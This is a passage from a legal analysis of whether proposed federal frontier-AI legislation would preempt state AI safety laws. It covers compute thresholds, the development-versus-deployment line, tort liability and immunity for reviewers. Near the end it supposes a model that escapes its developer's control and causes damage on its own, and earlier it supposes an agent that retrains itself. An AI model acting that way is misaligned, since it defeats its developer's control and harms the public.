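The role of state attorneys general is evidence both for and against field preemption. Under the July bill, those who opt in could sue for federal penalties of up to $1 million a day per violation. They could also ask the Under Secretary to review an overbroad redaction in a published assessment, and a review organization could refer violations to them. In *Arizona*, the Court objected to a state bringing cases that federal officials did not want to bring, but the FRONTIER Act would let states bring such cases.

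However, permission to enforce federal law does not include permission to make state law. A developer could argue that by specifying how states may take part, Congress meant to rule out other ways. *Arizona* offers some support. Federal law allowed state officers to perform immigration work under formal agreements with the US attorney general, and the Court treated those agreements as a reason to forbid Arizona's officers from making certain arrests on their own. In *Rice*, the Secretary of Agriculture could cooperate with state officials, but this did not protect the state's rules from preemption.

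State enforcement is therefore modest evidence against a federal field. One of the main reasons for displacing Arizona's registration law was that Congress wanted a single federal enforcer. State enforcement shows that Congress did not want one here, though it doesn't show that Congress wanted fifty sets of rules. Combined with the limited ban in section 9 and the presumption, it should be enough for the states to defeat a claim that the July bill occupies the whole field of catastrophic risk.

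A claim that federal law occupies a narrower field would have a better chance. Suppose a state required audit firms to get a state licence before they reviewed a frontier developer. Section 9 bars new obligations on developers, so it might not reach an obligation on auditors. But the bill sets detailed rules for who may get a federal licence and when the Under Secretary must revoke it. A court could reasonably find that Congress left no room for states to require their own licence for the same federal work.

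The November proposals would make field preemption very unlikely, because Congress would be planning for stronger state rules in the same field.

### Whether voluntary best practices could occupy the field

Some lawyers think Congress could displace state AI laws with far less. The Future of AI Innovation Act, from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, would codify the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing and standards body that would help federal agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for AI systems. Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that this would enable agencies to occupy the entire field of AI regulation and so impliedly displace state AI laws.

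Federal law is very unlikely to occupy the field, because companies may ignore voluntary practices. In *Rice*, *Arizona* and *Locke*, Congress had either written binding rules itself or told an agency to write them. Even under Title I of the tanker law, which allowed but did not require the Coast Guard to make binding rules, states could act until the Coast Guard made a decision.

The argument would be stronger if agencies used the best practices to write binding rules. But each agency can regulate only what Congress has put under its control, as the Supreme Court held in *Louisiana*. The FDA might adopt a practice as a rule for medical devices that use AI, and that rule could displace some state laws on those devices. It would not give the FDA or any other agency power over a developer's general safety framework. Separate rules for devices, aircraft and banks, even taken together, would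 not regulate frontier models as such.

Congress's choice of voluntary practices does not mean it decided that AI should have no mandatory rules. In *Puerto Rico v. ISLA Petroleum* (1988), oil companies argued that Congress had ended federal price controls on oil because it wanted the market to stay free of state controls as well. The Court disagreed and held that Puerto Rico could regulate gasoline prices. A gap in federal rules can displace state law when it results from "inaction joined with action", a phrase the Court later quoted from *ISLA* in *Arizona*. A comprehensive scheme that deliberately leaves one part uncontrolled can create such a gap, but a program of advice is not a scheme of that kind.

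The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also objects on constitutional grounds. It reads the Supreme Court's cases to mean that Congress may not bar state laws in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors. That reading is probably too strict, because *Murphy* also allows Congress to give private companies a right to be free of state regulation. But a statute that only requests advice from an agency neither regulates private actors nor gives them such a right.

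### National security and foreign affairs

The remaining argument is that frontier AI is too closely tied to national security for states to regulate. The Commerce Department acted on that concern in June 2026, when it used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock notes that this was in practice an order to withdraw the model from the public. *The Coming AI Preemption War*, an alert from the law firm Manatt, predicts that federal lawyers will argue that state laws based on computing thresholds intrude on national security and industrial policy, and calls such arguments unsettled.

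*Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) gives developers some help. Congress knew about Massachusetts's Burma law and did not expressly preempt it, but the Supreme Court did not treat that silence as approval. If Congress passed an AI statute without mentioning SB 53, California could not safely assume that its law would survive. But the Court in *Crosby* relied on more than the importance of foreign affairs. It compared the Massachusetts law with particular choices in a federal statute, such as limits on which investments the sanctions covered. Congress has made no comparable choices about frontier safety frameworks.

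*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Holocaust-era insurance case, goes further because the federal policy came from presidential agreements rather than a statute. But the Court suggested in a footnote that field preemption might fit best when a state takes a position on foreign policy with no serious claim to be acting within its traditional role. When a state does act within that role, the Court thought it might make sense to require a clear conflict with federal policy. SB 53 protects Californians from physical harm and requires a business to disclose its risks, so the clear-conflict requirement should apply to it.

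A developer might also cite *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), where the Court struck down an Oregon inheritance law without relying on a conflicting statute or treaty. Under that law, Oregon judges had to decide whether foreign governments respected property rights, and some had criticized communist countries from the bench. The frontier laws do not require any state official to judge a foreign government, and they apply to American and foreign developers alike.

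Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* makes the strongest reply to the national security argument. It argues that AI's importance to security and diplomacy gives Congress reasons to regulate it, "not reasons why states cannot." Under *Rice*, a dominant federal interest can persuade a court that a federal law excludes the states, so this reply would be weaker if Congress passed a detailed statute. But the court needs a federal law to interpret. In *Hines*, the Court relied on the complete registration system Congress had created.

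*Virginia Uranium* supports the reply too. Uranium is essential to nuclear weapons and power plants, and the dissenters raised the country's need for a domestic supply. Six justices still let Virginia keep the nation's largest known deposit in the ground, because Congress had left mining on private land to the states. If federal officials needed the uranium, they could use the power Congress had given them to buy or seize the land.

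## Step five: check whether the definitions can carry the test

Express, conflict and field preemption all require a judge to compare a state duty with a federal one as they apply to the same thing. That was fairly easy for a sloop or a tanker. An AI model is harder to identify because its developer may retrain it after release, customers may alter their own copies, and someone may train a much smaller model to imitate it. Before applying any of the tests, we have to establish which version of a model is at issue, who did what to it, and when. The statutes and bills often leave at least one of these unspecified.

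### What 10^26 operations measures

An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. For a standard language model, engineers estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold.

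The July text of the U.S. House's FRONTIER Act counts later training toward the total, as the state laws do. If the developer used another 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and the developer would have a frontier model.

The result is less clear when two companies do the work. Suppose one company publishes the weights of the smaller model and a start-up does the extra training. The bill counts "the original training run" without specifying whose it must be, so the start-up may become a frontier developer after doing less than a fifth of the computing. If the published model was already over the threshold, even a hobbyist who fine-tunes it on one computer has arguably "trained" a frontier model. A court would probably resist that result, but it would find little support in the definition for doing so.

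The bill also counts computing for any "other substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a frontier model "is deployed", such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Such a change may need no training. The definition is circular too, because it applies only to a model that is already a frontier model, and the count is supposed to be how that is determined.

### Why capability has separated from training compute

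*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) made the original case for this kind of definition, because larger training runs were producing more capable models and many of the new capabilities, such as automated hacking, could do harm. The think tank LawAI argued in 2025 that a compute threshold, combined with other measures, was still preferable to one based on the developer, because a threshold should be clear, measurable and verifiable. Both also recommended that regulators keep updating the threshold. Updates are more urgent now that developers have several ways to improve a model without a larger training run.

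Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The definitions count the computing used to train the small model but not the computing used to train the larger one. An early version of RAISE covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computing, probably in response to the low-cost R1 model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CSIS thinks New York dropped the provision because other techniques could also produce small, powerful models. The FRONTIER Act deals with distillation only in emergencies, when an order against a dangerous model extends by default to later models trained "in substantial part" on that model's outputs. Before an emergency, a distilled model below the threshold carries no federal duties.

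Developers can also use more computing power when a model is run. Since 2024 they have sold "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering, and the same weights often do better on hard problems when given more time. None of the definitions counts that computing power, so a developer can make a model more capable without changing its legal status.

Finally, training methods keep getting more efficient. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2025 would take 2.5 × 10^25 in 2027.

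Evidence from 2026 suggests that the threshold is already a poor guide to which models matter most. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, all from 2025) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The three did not include Anthropic's Mythos, whose ability to find software vulnerabilities had led the White House to consider government review of models before release. Either Mythos was below the threshold, and the definition excluded the model that most worried federal officials, or outsiders lacked the information to place it above. The second possibility would be a problem for enforcement, because an attorney general may not know which companies the law covers.

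A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass the compute threshold the European Union chose in 2023.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a compute threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. Mistakes in a filter are tolerable because an agency can look more closely and clear a harmless model. They matter more in a preemption statute, where the same threshold can determine which government has the power to examine a model.

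### Federal duties for frontier models, but a bar that says "AI model"

The FRONTIER Act's federal duties apply to developers of frontier models, but its bar on new state duties, in section 9, refers to developers of any "AI model". The bill relies on a 2020 statute to define that term. That statute, codified in the U.S. Code as the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, defines "artificial intelligence" as a kind of "machine-based system" but does not define a model. A court could treat the two terms as the same, which would make an ordinary spam filter an AI model, or it could follow engineers' usage of "model". The sponsors' June draft avoided this problem by defining a model as a set of learned parameter values.

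Two examples show how far the bar and the duties can diverge. Both assume that Congress has passed the July text.

#### A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations

Suppose a company's only model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. The company has no duties under the FRONTIER Act, however capable the model is. Oregon then passes a law covering models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the level at which the European Union's strictest duties begin. The law requires developers to publish a safety plan and report any theft of a model's weights.

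Oregon could probably require the plan. Section 9's bar on disclosure rules depends on the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, and under that definition a model below the frontier threshold cannot pose such a risk. The company would object that the drafters could have written "frontier model" in section 9 but wrote "AI model", so they must have meant something broader. But a court would normally apply the bill's definition, even if "AI model" then covers little more than "frontier model".

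The theft-reporting requirement is at greater risk of preemption because section 9's clause on "safety or security incidents" has no such limit. Oregon could argue that the clause's reference to stolen weights excludes this company's, since the bill defines a "model weight" as a parameter in a frontier model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan also summarizes the clause as covering frontier AI. The company would answer that stolen weights are only one example in the clause and that any theft from an AI company is a security incident. If the company won, Oregon could make it publish a safety plan but not report a theft, and no federal rule would require the report either.

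#### A lab with $3 billion of spending and no revenue

Suppose a lab has never sold anything but has spent $3 billion over three years on a frontier model that only its own researchers use. Without revenue, it is not a "large" developer under the bill, however much it spends. It would have to report critical safety incidents, but it would not have to publish a framework, hire an auditor, register its owners or send the government summaries of the risks from internal use. It would not have to produce a transparency report until it deployed a model.

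The three state laws leave the same gap, because they also define large developers by revenue. If California amended SB 53 to close it by covering labs with high spending, section 9 would block the amendment, because the model is a frontier model, the framework concerns catastrophic risk, and the obligation would be "new" on any reading of that word. No government could then make the lab publish a safety plan. The Secretary of Commerce could still issue an emergency order against its model, but would have little routine information to base the order on.

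The sponsors seem unlikely to have wanted this. A statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office praises the bill for sparing "smaller innovators" unnecessary federal rules, and a lab that spends a billion dollars a year is not small. Having a rich parent company might not bring the lab under the rules either. Developers must count their affiliates' revenue, but the bill defines an affiliate as a company that controls, or is controlled by, another "through an intermediary". Read literally, that leaves out a parent that owns the lab directly.

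#### Thresholds that can only go up

These gaps could grow, because section 3 lets the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but only Congress could lower them. The Under Secretary must consider efficiency improvements, even though better training methods are often a reason to lower a compute threshold.

If the Under Secretary raised the revenue or spending threshold, some developers would lose their framework and audit duties while still making frontier models. Section 9 would still protect them from new state duties on the same subjects. Raising the compute threshold would also narrow the definition of catastrophic risk, so states could probably regain power over safety plans and audits for the models that dropped out, though the bar on state incident-reporting rules might stay.

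The section that gives this power repeats the bill's mistake of citing numbered definitions by letter. A court could easily fix this because each letter's place in the alphabet matches the number of the intended definition. For example, "l" is the twelfth letter, and "frontier model" is the twelfth definition. A harder mistake to correct is the requirement that the Under Secretary consider how a new threshold would affect companies "subject to sections 5 and 6". The transparency duties are in section 4, and section 6 says only that larger developers must also meet the duties of smaller ones. A company challenging a threshold could therefore dispute which effects the Under Secretary had to consider.

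### Whether development can be separated from deployment

Many federal proposals would bar states from regulating model development but let them regulate deployment, which roughly means what happens once other people can use a model. The June draft barred state laws "specifically regulating" development. The July bill's exception for deployment rules does not cover duties on model development, and the bill does not define development.

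The June draft did, and Bullock quotes the definition in full. It covered a developer's acts before deployment, including setting training objectives, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it was safe enough to deploy. Here is how four state rules would fare:

- **An audit of training data.** A state requires developers to check training data for bias before releasing a model. This regulates development under the June definition. The July bill would not bar it, because bias is not a catastrophic risk, although the exception for deployment rules would not protect it either.
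- **A duty to report safety tests.** A state makes developers disclose any tests they ran but does not require testing. Just Security uses a similar law to show how unclear the line is, because the tests are part of development but the report need not be. The July bill avoids the question for tests of catastrophic risk by listing their results as a barred subject.
- **A fine-tune after release.** A developer retrains a model that is already on the market, and a state requires a new risk assessment. The retraining happens after deployment. But the June draft defined a model by its parameter values, so changing them arguably creates a new model that the developer has not yet deployed. Both sides could rely on the text.
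- **An agent that changes its own tools.** A customer's AI agent writes a program and starts using it to move money. The model's parameters stay the same, so a state rule on this falls on the deployment side. If the agent also retrained itself, the parameters would change, but the developer might not have "performed or directed" the change, as the June definition required.

*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* makes the best case for the line, and argues that Bullock overlooked the word "model". Only a few companies train leading models, but people build hundreds of thousands of AI systems a year by putting existing models into products. State laws often call the builders of those products "developers", but the June draft treated most of their work as deployment. Idaho's chatbot law, for example, puts its duties on whoever offers the chatbot to the public. A company can meet those duties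 with filters, account settings, crisis referrals and human review, without retraining the model. On this view, the draft would have displaced the frontier laws and a few others, such as parts of California's law on disclosing training data.

Opponents reply that some harms start in training and that states have to regulate them there. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that companies using a model cannot correct its bias or stop it from imitating an artist, because they have no access to its weights or training data. A state law about a hiring tool or a chatbot might therefore force changes in a model's training, and a developer could ask a court to treat the law as regulation of development.

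The Supreme Court has sometimes looked past a law's wording in this way. *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012) concerned a California ban on selling meat from pigs too sick or injured to walk. Federal law barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses. The Court unanimously held that the sales ban was preempted as applied to federally inspected slaughterhouses because it in effect regulated how they operated. Bullock expects courts to treat a law the same way if companies can realistically comply only by changing how they develop models. *A Missing Word* doubts that such a law would "specifically" regulate model development, and the word "specifically" does make the June clause narrower than the one in *National Meat*.

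ARI overstates how much has to happen in training. A filter can block many requests to imitate a singer, and companies that use open-weight models do have the weights. But the essay's solution also has a weakness. Many filters are trained models, so a state that demanded a better filter could be telling a company how to train one.

The line should be clear enough for most laws about particular uses of AI. It is least clear when one company trains a model, sells the product and updates both every few weeks, as the leading developers do. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that many state laws put duties on both developers and deployers, or require risk assessments before release for systems that employers will later use. A court might have to divide such a law. If Colorado's new act covers a company that trains models and another that only builds hiring software, a clause like the June draft's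 could exempt only the first.

### What changing broadband's label did to state law

Communications law shows what can happen when state power depends on how officials classify a changing technology. Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, the FCC may regulate a "telecommunications service", which carries users' data unchanged, much like a telephone company. It has far less power over an "information service", which lets people do things such as store and retrieve information. Broadband has features of both, and its label has kept changing:

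- In 2002 the FCC classified cable broadband as an information service. The Supreme Court accepted this in *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X* (2005) because the statute was ambiguous and the agency's reading was reasonable.
- In 2015 the FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service so that it could impose net neutrality rules.
- In 2017 it voted to change the label back and repeal most of the rules.
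- In 2024 it chose telecommunications again.
- In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit rejected that choice and held that broadband is an information service.

Broadband's legal label changed far more often than the service customers bought, and the label affected what states could do. A 2021 New York law required broadband companies to offer low-income households a plan for $15 a month. The companies argued that the law conflicted with the FCC's decision not to regulate prices. In *New York State Telecommunications Association v. James* (2024), the Second Circuit upheld the law, reasoning that the FCC had no power to set prices for an information service, so its failure to set them could not displace state law. If broadband had been a telecommunications service, the FCC would have had that power, and the companies would have had a much stronger argument that it had deliberately left prices to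 the market.

The deregulatory label therefore gave states more room to regulate, consistent with *Mozilla*, where the FCC could not preempt what it had no authority to regulate. Similarly, if a model fell outside a federal AI law's definition of a frontier model, its developer would have a weaker claim that state rules conflicted with federal ones or entered a field occupied by federal law.

The comparison fails if Congress adds an express preemption clause. The 1996 act had no general bar on state regulation of information services, whereas section 9 could still restrict states after the federal duties no longer applied. AI classifications could also change faster, because a developer could turn an ordinary model into a frontier model with one more round of training, while the FCC needed a formal proceeding to reclassify broadband.

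### How Congress could repair the definitions

Congress could let an agency fill in the definitions, but it would have to say so clearly. Courts used to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute under *Chevron* deference, which the FCC relied on in *Brand X*. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may find an agency's reasoning persuasive. The Sixth Circuit relied on *Loper Bright* when it rejected the FCC's latest classification of broadband. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists the end of *Chevron* among the legal obstacles to updating definitions quickly.

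Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term, and courts then check mainly that the agency stayed within the limits of that authority. The FRONTIER Act grants this authority for "substantial modification" but not for "AI model", "development" or anything else in section 9, so the Under Secretary's view of what states may do would not bind a court.

Giving the Under Secretary that power would recreate the broadband problem, because each administration could redraw the states' authority. The agency might also leave the definition unchanged. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold and that the EU law mentions efficiency gains. But Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that the Commission had not committed to a change, despite calls for one from experts and EU governments. The Center for Data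 Innovation wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities instead. That would track the risk better, but a developer can estimate a training run's computing in advance and may not learn what a model can do until after testing it.

Matching the bar on state law to the federal duties would help more than delegation and would be simple to draft. Section 9 could protect a developer from state duties on a subject only while it had a federal duty on the same subject. Oregon could then demand theft reports from the company with the smaller model, and California could require a framework from the lab with no revenue. If the Under Secretary raised a threshold, states would automatically regain power over the developers that fell below it.

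A sunset date would limit the damage from a bad definition by making the bar on state laws expire. The June draft included a three-year limit and yearly recommendations on definitions, but the sponsors dropped both from the July bill. A sunset gives Congress a reason to revisit the law, but Congress may extend the bar instead of letting it expire. The 1998 ban on state taxes on internet access was supposed to last three years, but Congress kept extending it and made it permanent in 2016. Companies also become less certain which state laws will revive as a sunset approaches.

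A waiver process would let a state ask permission to keep a stricter rule. California regulated car emissions before the federal government did, and carmakers began asking for national standards when New York, Pennsylvania and other states considered their own rules. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes how Congress compromised in 1967 by displacing state emissions rules for new cars but letting California seek a waiver, since industry could accept two standards but not more. Congress later let other states adopt standards identical to California's.

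The Environmental Protection Agency must grant the waiver unless California's case fails one of a few statutory tests, but the waiver's value has depended on who held power in Washington. The agency withdrew part of a waiver in 2019 and restored it in 2022. In 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked three waivers by legislation, and California sued.

An AI waiver could let Illinois keep its audit rule while other states chose between the Illinois and federal versions. But two parts of the car emissions law would be hard to apply to AI. California must need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", which originally meant the smog over Los Angeles. Illinois would have trouble showing that a model available everywhere is unusually dangerous in Illinois. California's standards, taken together, must also be at least as protective as the federal ones. Officials can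 measure tailpipe emissions, but they have no comparable way to measure how much protection a safety framework or an audit provides.

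## Step six: separate general law and injury suits from AI-specific rules

If a federal law displaced every state rule written for AI developers, state laws that apply to everyone would remain. A person injured by a model could still sue its developer for negligence. These suits need separate treatment because damages compensate the victim and also push the company to change its conduct, as a regulation would. If a court finds a claim preempted because of that regulatory effect, the victim loses compensation that federal law may not replace.

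### Damages inside a federal field

Over three days in November 1974, plutonium from a Kerr-McGee fuel plant in Oklahoma contaminated Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst at the plant, and her apartment, ruining many of her belongings. She died that month in an unrelated car accident. Her father sued under Oklahoma tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. A jury awarded $505,000 for the injuries and property damage, plus $10 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others.

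Kerr-McGee had a good preemption argument. The Supreme Court had just held in *Pacific Gas* that the federal government occupied the field of nuclear safety, and $10 million in punitive damages for letting plutonium escape looks a lot like safety regulation. Federal investigators had found only one violation in the incident, a failure to record the dates of two urine samples.

In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless held, five to four, that federal law did not displace punitive damages. Congress had created no federal remedy for radiation injuries, and Justice Byron White doubted that it would silently "remove all means of judicial recourse for those injured by illegal conduct". He also relied on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which arranged insurance for nuclear accidents and capped liability at $560 million for each. Congress had passed the act because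 companies feared ruinous suits under state law, so it must have assumed such suits were possible.

Justice Harry Blackmun objected in dissent that Congress had barred the states from regulating nuclear safety because they lacked the expertise, yet the Court was letting a jury punish a plant for failing to meet the jury's own standards. White admitted the tension but concluded that Congress had chosen to tolerate it. He added that a damages claim could still fail if it conflicted with federal law.

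*Silkwood* suggests that injury suits could continue even if a court found that Congress had occupied the field of catastrophic AI risk. The FRONTIER Act would give injured people no federal claim against a developer, so Justice White's point about lost remedies applies directly. But White could draw on decades of congressional statements about state tort law, and a new AI statute would have no such history.

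### When a verdict counts as a state "requirement"

*Silkwood* involved no express preemption clause, but the Cipollone family's suit against the cigarette maker Liggett did. Rose Cipollone smoked for 42 years and died of lung cancer in 1984. Her family claimed that Liggett had failed to warn her and had misled smokers. A 1965 federal statute barred states from requiring additional "statements" about smoking and health, and the Supreme Court held that it did not preempt injury suits. A 1969 amendment was broader, barring any state "requirement or prohibition" based on smoking and health in cigarette advertising or promotion.

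In the Supreme Court's *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), Justice Stevens wrote for four justices that the new phrase covers duties under the common law, which judges develop case by case. Two more justices agreed on that point. The family could not claim that Liggett's advertising after 1969 should have carried stronger warnings. It could still claim that the company had broken an express promise, lied about material facts or been careless in its research.

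*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) applied the same idea to medical devices. Charles Riegel was seriously injured when a balloon catheter burst in his coronary artery during surgery, after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure stated on its label. As in *Lohr*, the federal clause barred state requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Lora Lohr's pacemaker had reached the market because it resembled earlier devices, but the FDA had reviewed Riegel's catheter in detail and approved its design and label. The Court ruled eight to one that this approval was a federal requirement and that it displaced the Riegels' claims.

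The Riegels had argued that New York's negligence law applied to everything and so was not a requirement for devices. Justice Antonin Scalia answered that the clause made no exception for general duties. He also thought juries were poor judges of medical design because they see the injured patient but not the patients the device helped. When Justice Ginsburg quoted White's line about judicial recourse in her dissent, Scalia replied that removing such recourse is exactly what this kind of express clause does. *Silkwood* therefore protects victims much less once Congress has written a clause that covers their claims.

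### What *Durnell* changed in 2026

John Durnell used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, the active ingredient, was unlikely to cause cancer and had approved the label without a warning.

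Federal pesticide law bars state labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, decided on June 25, 2026, Durnell argued that Missouri's requirements matched the federal ones because both require adequate warnings. Most courts had accepted that argument, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected it by seven votes to two. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the argument operated at "far too high a level of generality". The proper comparison was with the particular label that the EPA had approved and that Monsanto had to use.

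Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, answered that approving a label does not create a requirement and that the decision left Durnell without a remedy. Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto over cancer warning* (2026) reported that the ruling blocked thousands of state lawsuits.

Both sides in *Durnell* already accepted that tort duties can be state requirements. The decision made it harder for plaintiffs to save a claim from preemption by pointing to a broad federal duty that sounds like the state one. The law firm Dechert expects the reasoning to reach other products with similar clauses, such as over-the-counter drugs and cosmetics. But the Court had only a labeling claim before it, because the same jury had rejected Durnell's negligence and defective-design claims, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SCOTUS Holds FIFRA Expressly Preempts State Law Failure to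 Warn Claims*. Kavanaugh also noted that a state could still ban a pesticide outright.

The July FRONTIER Act lacks both features that decided *Durnell*. Section 9 does not use the pesticide statute's words "in addition to or different from", and no federal official would approve a developer's safety framework before the company published it. If a later bill combined that wording with federal approval of each framework, a developer could cite *Durnell* to argue that a jury cannot require stronger safeguards.

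### Four kinds of liability under section 9

Section 9 could preempt jury verdicts, because it bars any state "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that imposes new substantive obligations on its three subjects. In *Sprietsma*, the propeller case, a clause covering only "a law or regulation" did not preempt common-law claims. Section 9 adds the word "requirement," which brings it closer to the clause in *Cipollone*. Injured people may therefore need the exception for generally applicable laws that "do not target artificial intelligence developers" to preserve their claims.

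Courts have recently read such an exception broadly. Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck hit his parked tractor-trailer, and he sued the broker that had hired the trucking company despite its poor safety rating. Federal law displaces many state trucking rules but preserves states' "safety regulatory authority" over motor vehicles. All nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026) that this exception allowed his ordinary negligence claim. They rejected the broker's argument that the exception would leave little of the preemption rule in force.

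Ordinary negligence is the easiest of the four examples to classify under section 9 because it does not target AI developers. Drivers, surgeons and software companies all have the same duty to take reasonable care.

Product liability, which makes sellers pay for injuries from defective products, is also general law. But if a court decides that an AI model is not a "product" and the legislature responds by adding AI models to the statute, the exception might not cover that amendment, because it singles out AI. An amendment that covered all software would be safer. Even with the AI-specific amendment, only some claims would need the exception. A claim that a model's design was defective concerns none of the three barred subjects, but a claim that the developer failed to warn the public about catastrophic risk concerns disclosure.

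A general consumer protection statute, such as a ban on deceptive business practices, should also survive. Without an exception, it might not. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), frequent flyers sued the airline for making their miles less valuable. The Supreme Court held that the airline deregulation statute preempted their claim under Illinois's consumer fraud act, even though that act applied to every industry. Section 9 would protect such an act, but probably not a regulation issued under it that set disclosure rules only for AI developers.

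The fourth example is a state law that creates liability only for AI catastrophes. It plainly targets developers, so the exception does not apply. But the law may not need the exception, because the main ban covers duties to disclose, undergo an audit or report an incident, and does not obviously cover a duty to pay for a disaster. That could change if the state excused developers who had passed an outside audit, because a developer would argue that the state was using the threat of liability to impose an audit.

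Courts may also look past a law's wording when they decide what it targets. Just Security suggests that the White House took the phrase "generally applicable" from cases on religious freedom. In one of those cases, *Church of the Lukumi Babalu Aye v. Hialeah* (1993), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida city's rules on killing animals. The rules used mostly neutral language, but their exemptions meant they covered little besides one religion's sacrifices. Under section 9, a court might similarly suspect that a state law covering "any company that spends $1 billion a year on computing" targets AI, even if the law never mentions it.

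### A negligence suit over a missing audit

Suppose someone releases a pathogen with a model's help. Survivors sue the developer, claiming that a careful company would have hired an outside auditor and published its test results. A verdict for them would in effect require developers to do both, and auditing and risk disclosure are covered subjects.

Section 9 probably would not bar the survivors' suit. The developer could borrow from *Durnell* and argue that "take reasonable care" is too general a description of what the survivors want, and that the real obligation is to audit a frontier model, which only AI developers can owe. *Montgomery* gives this argument some support, because the Court there classified the claim by what it concerned in practice, which was trucks. But the exception in section 9 protects general *laws*, and every general law becomes specific when a jury applies it. If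 that disqualified negligence law, the exception would save almost nothing.

In many states, breaking a safety statute can count as negligence. But if section 9 displaced SB 53's duty to publish a framework, a negligence suit based on a breach of that duty would be at greater risk of preemption, because the survivors would be using it to enforce a displaced rule. It would be safer for them to rely on a breach of the federal duty, which *Lohr* allows. Ordinary conflict preemption would also still apply, as in *Geier* and *Wyeth*. For example, a verdict that punished a developer for withholding details a federal official had ordered it to keep secret would be vulnerable to preemption.

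The survivors would also have to prove that an audit or publication would have prevented the attack, which could be hard. A simpler claim is that the developer released the model despite test results showing the danger. That claim concerns the decision to release, so it does not depend on any of the three subjects. It resembles the research claims that survived in *Cipollone*.

### Immunity for licensed reviewers

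The survivors would have much less chance against a federally licensed organization that had reviewed the model. The U.S. House's July text would make such a reviewer immune from all federal and state claims for losses from a catastrophic risk that materialized, if it was licensed when it assessed the model.

The only exception is a federal claim for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct". The bill takes the definition of that term from a law that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Under that definition, which even serious carelessness does not meet, a plaintiff must show that the reviewer acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew there was no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit.

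The bill adds further hurdles:

- The plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.
- A reviewer that followed its obligations under the bill and the Under Secretary's rules and recommendations has not committed willful misconduct as a matter of law.
- Only federal courts may hear the case, and the plaintiff cannot demand documents until the reviewer has had a chance to seek dismissal and the court has ruled on any such request.
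- Property owners have no claim at all. If a cyberattack destroyed a power station without hurting anyone, its owner could not sue even a corrupt reviewer.

Supporters can argue that few organizations would do this work if one missed danger could cost them billions of dollars. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power, but the Price-Anderson Act combined its cap on liability with insurance and government money for victims. The FRONTIER Act would provide no fund. It would rely mainly on the threat of losing a licence and on victims' claims against the developer, who is not covered by the immunity. The immunity also does not cover the auditors who check a developer's compliance each year, unless they hold a federal licence and assessed the model under it.

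### Liability for what other people do with a model

The White House framework of March 2026 would protect developers more directly. According to Just Security, it would bar states from penalizing developers for a "third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". It would also preserve generally applicable state law. Suppose a fraudster uses a model to imitate a victim's relative, and the victim sues the developer for negligently leaving out safeguards. The two provisions then conflict, because the claim rests on general law but the immediate cause of the loss was a third party's crime.

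The word "penalize" might resolve some cases. A fine is a penalty, and so, in ordinary speech, are punitive damages, but an award that only compensates the victim is harder to call a penalty. Just Security expects a broader effect and objects that state law has long held manufacturers responsible for defects that make foreseeable misuse more likely.

Congress passed a similar law in 2005. It bars most suits against gun makers over crimes committed with their guns, but it lists exceptions, including one for companies that knowingly break laws on selling or marketing guns. The White House proposal has no comparable list. After a catastrophe, it would protect the developer if a terrorist had used its model to design a weapon, but apparently not if the model had escaped the developer's control and done the damage on its own, because no third party would have broken the law. The July FRONTIER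 Act contains no such protection.

### Whether general law is enough

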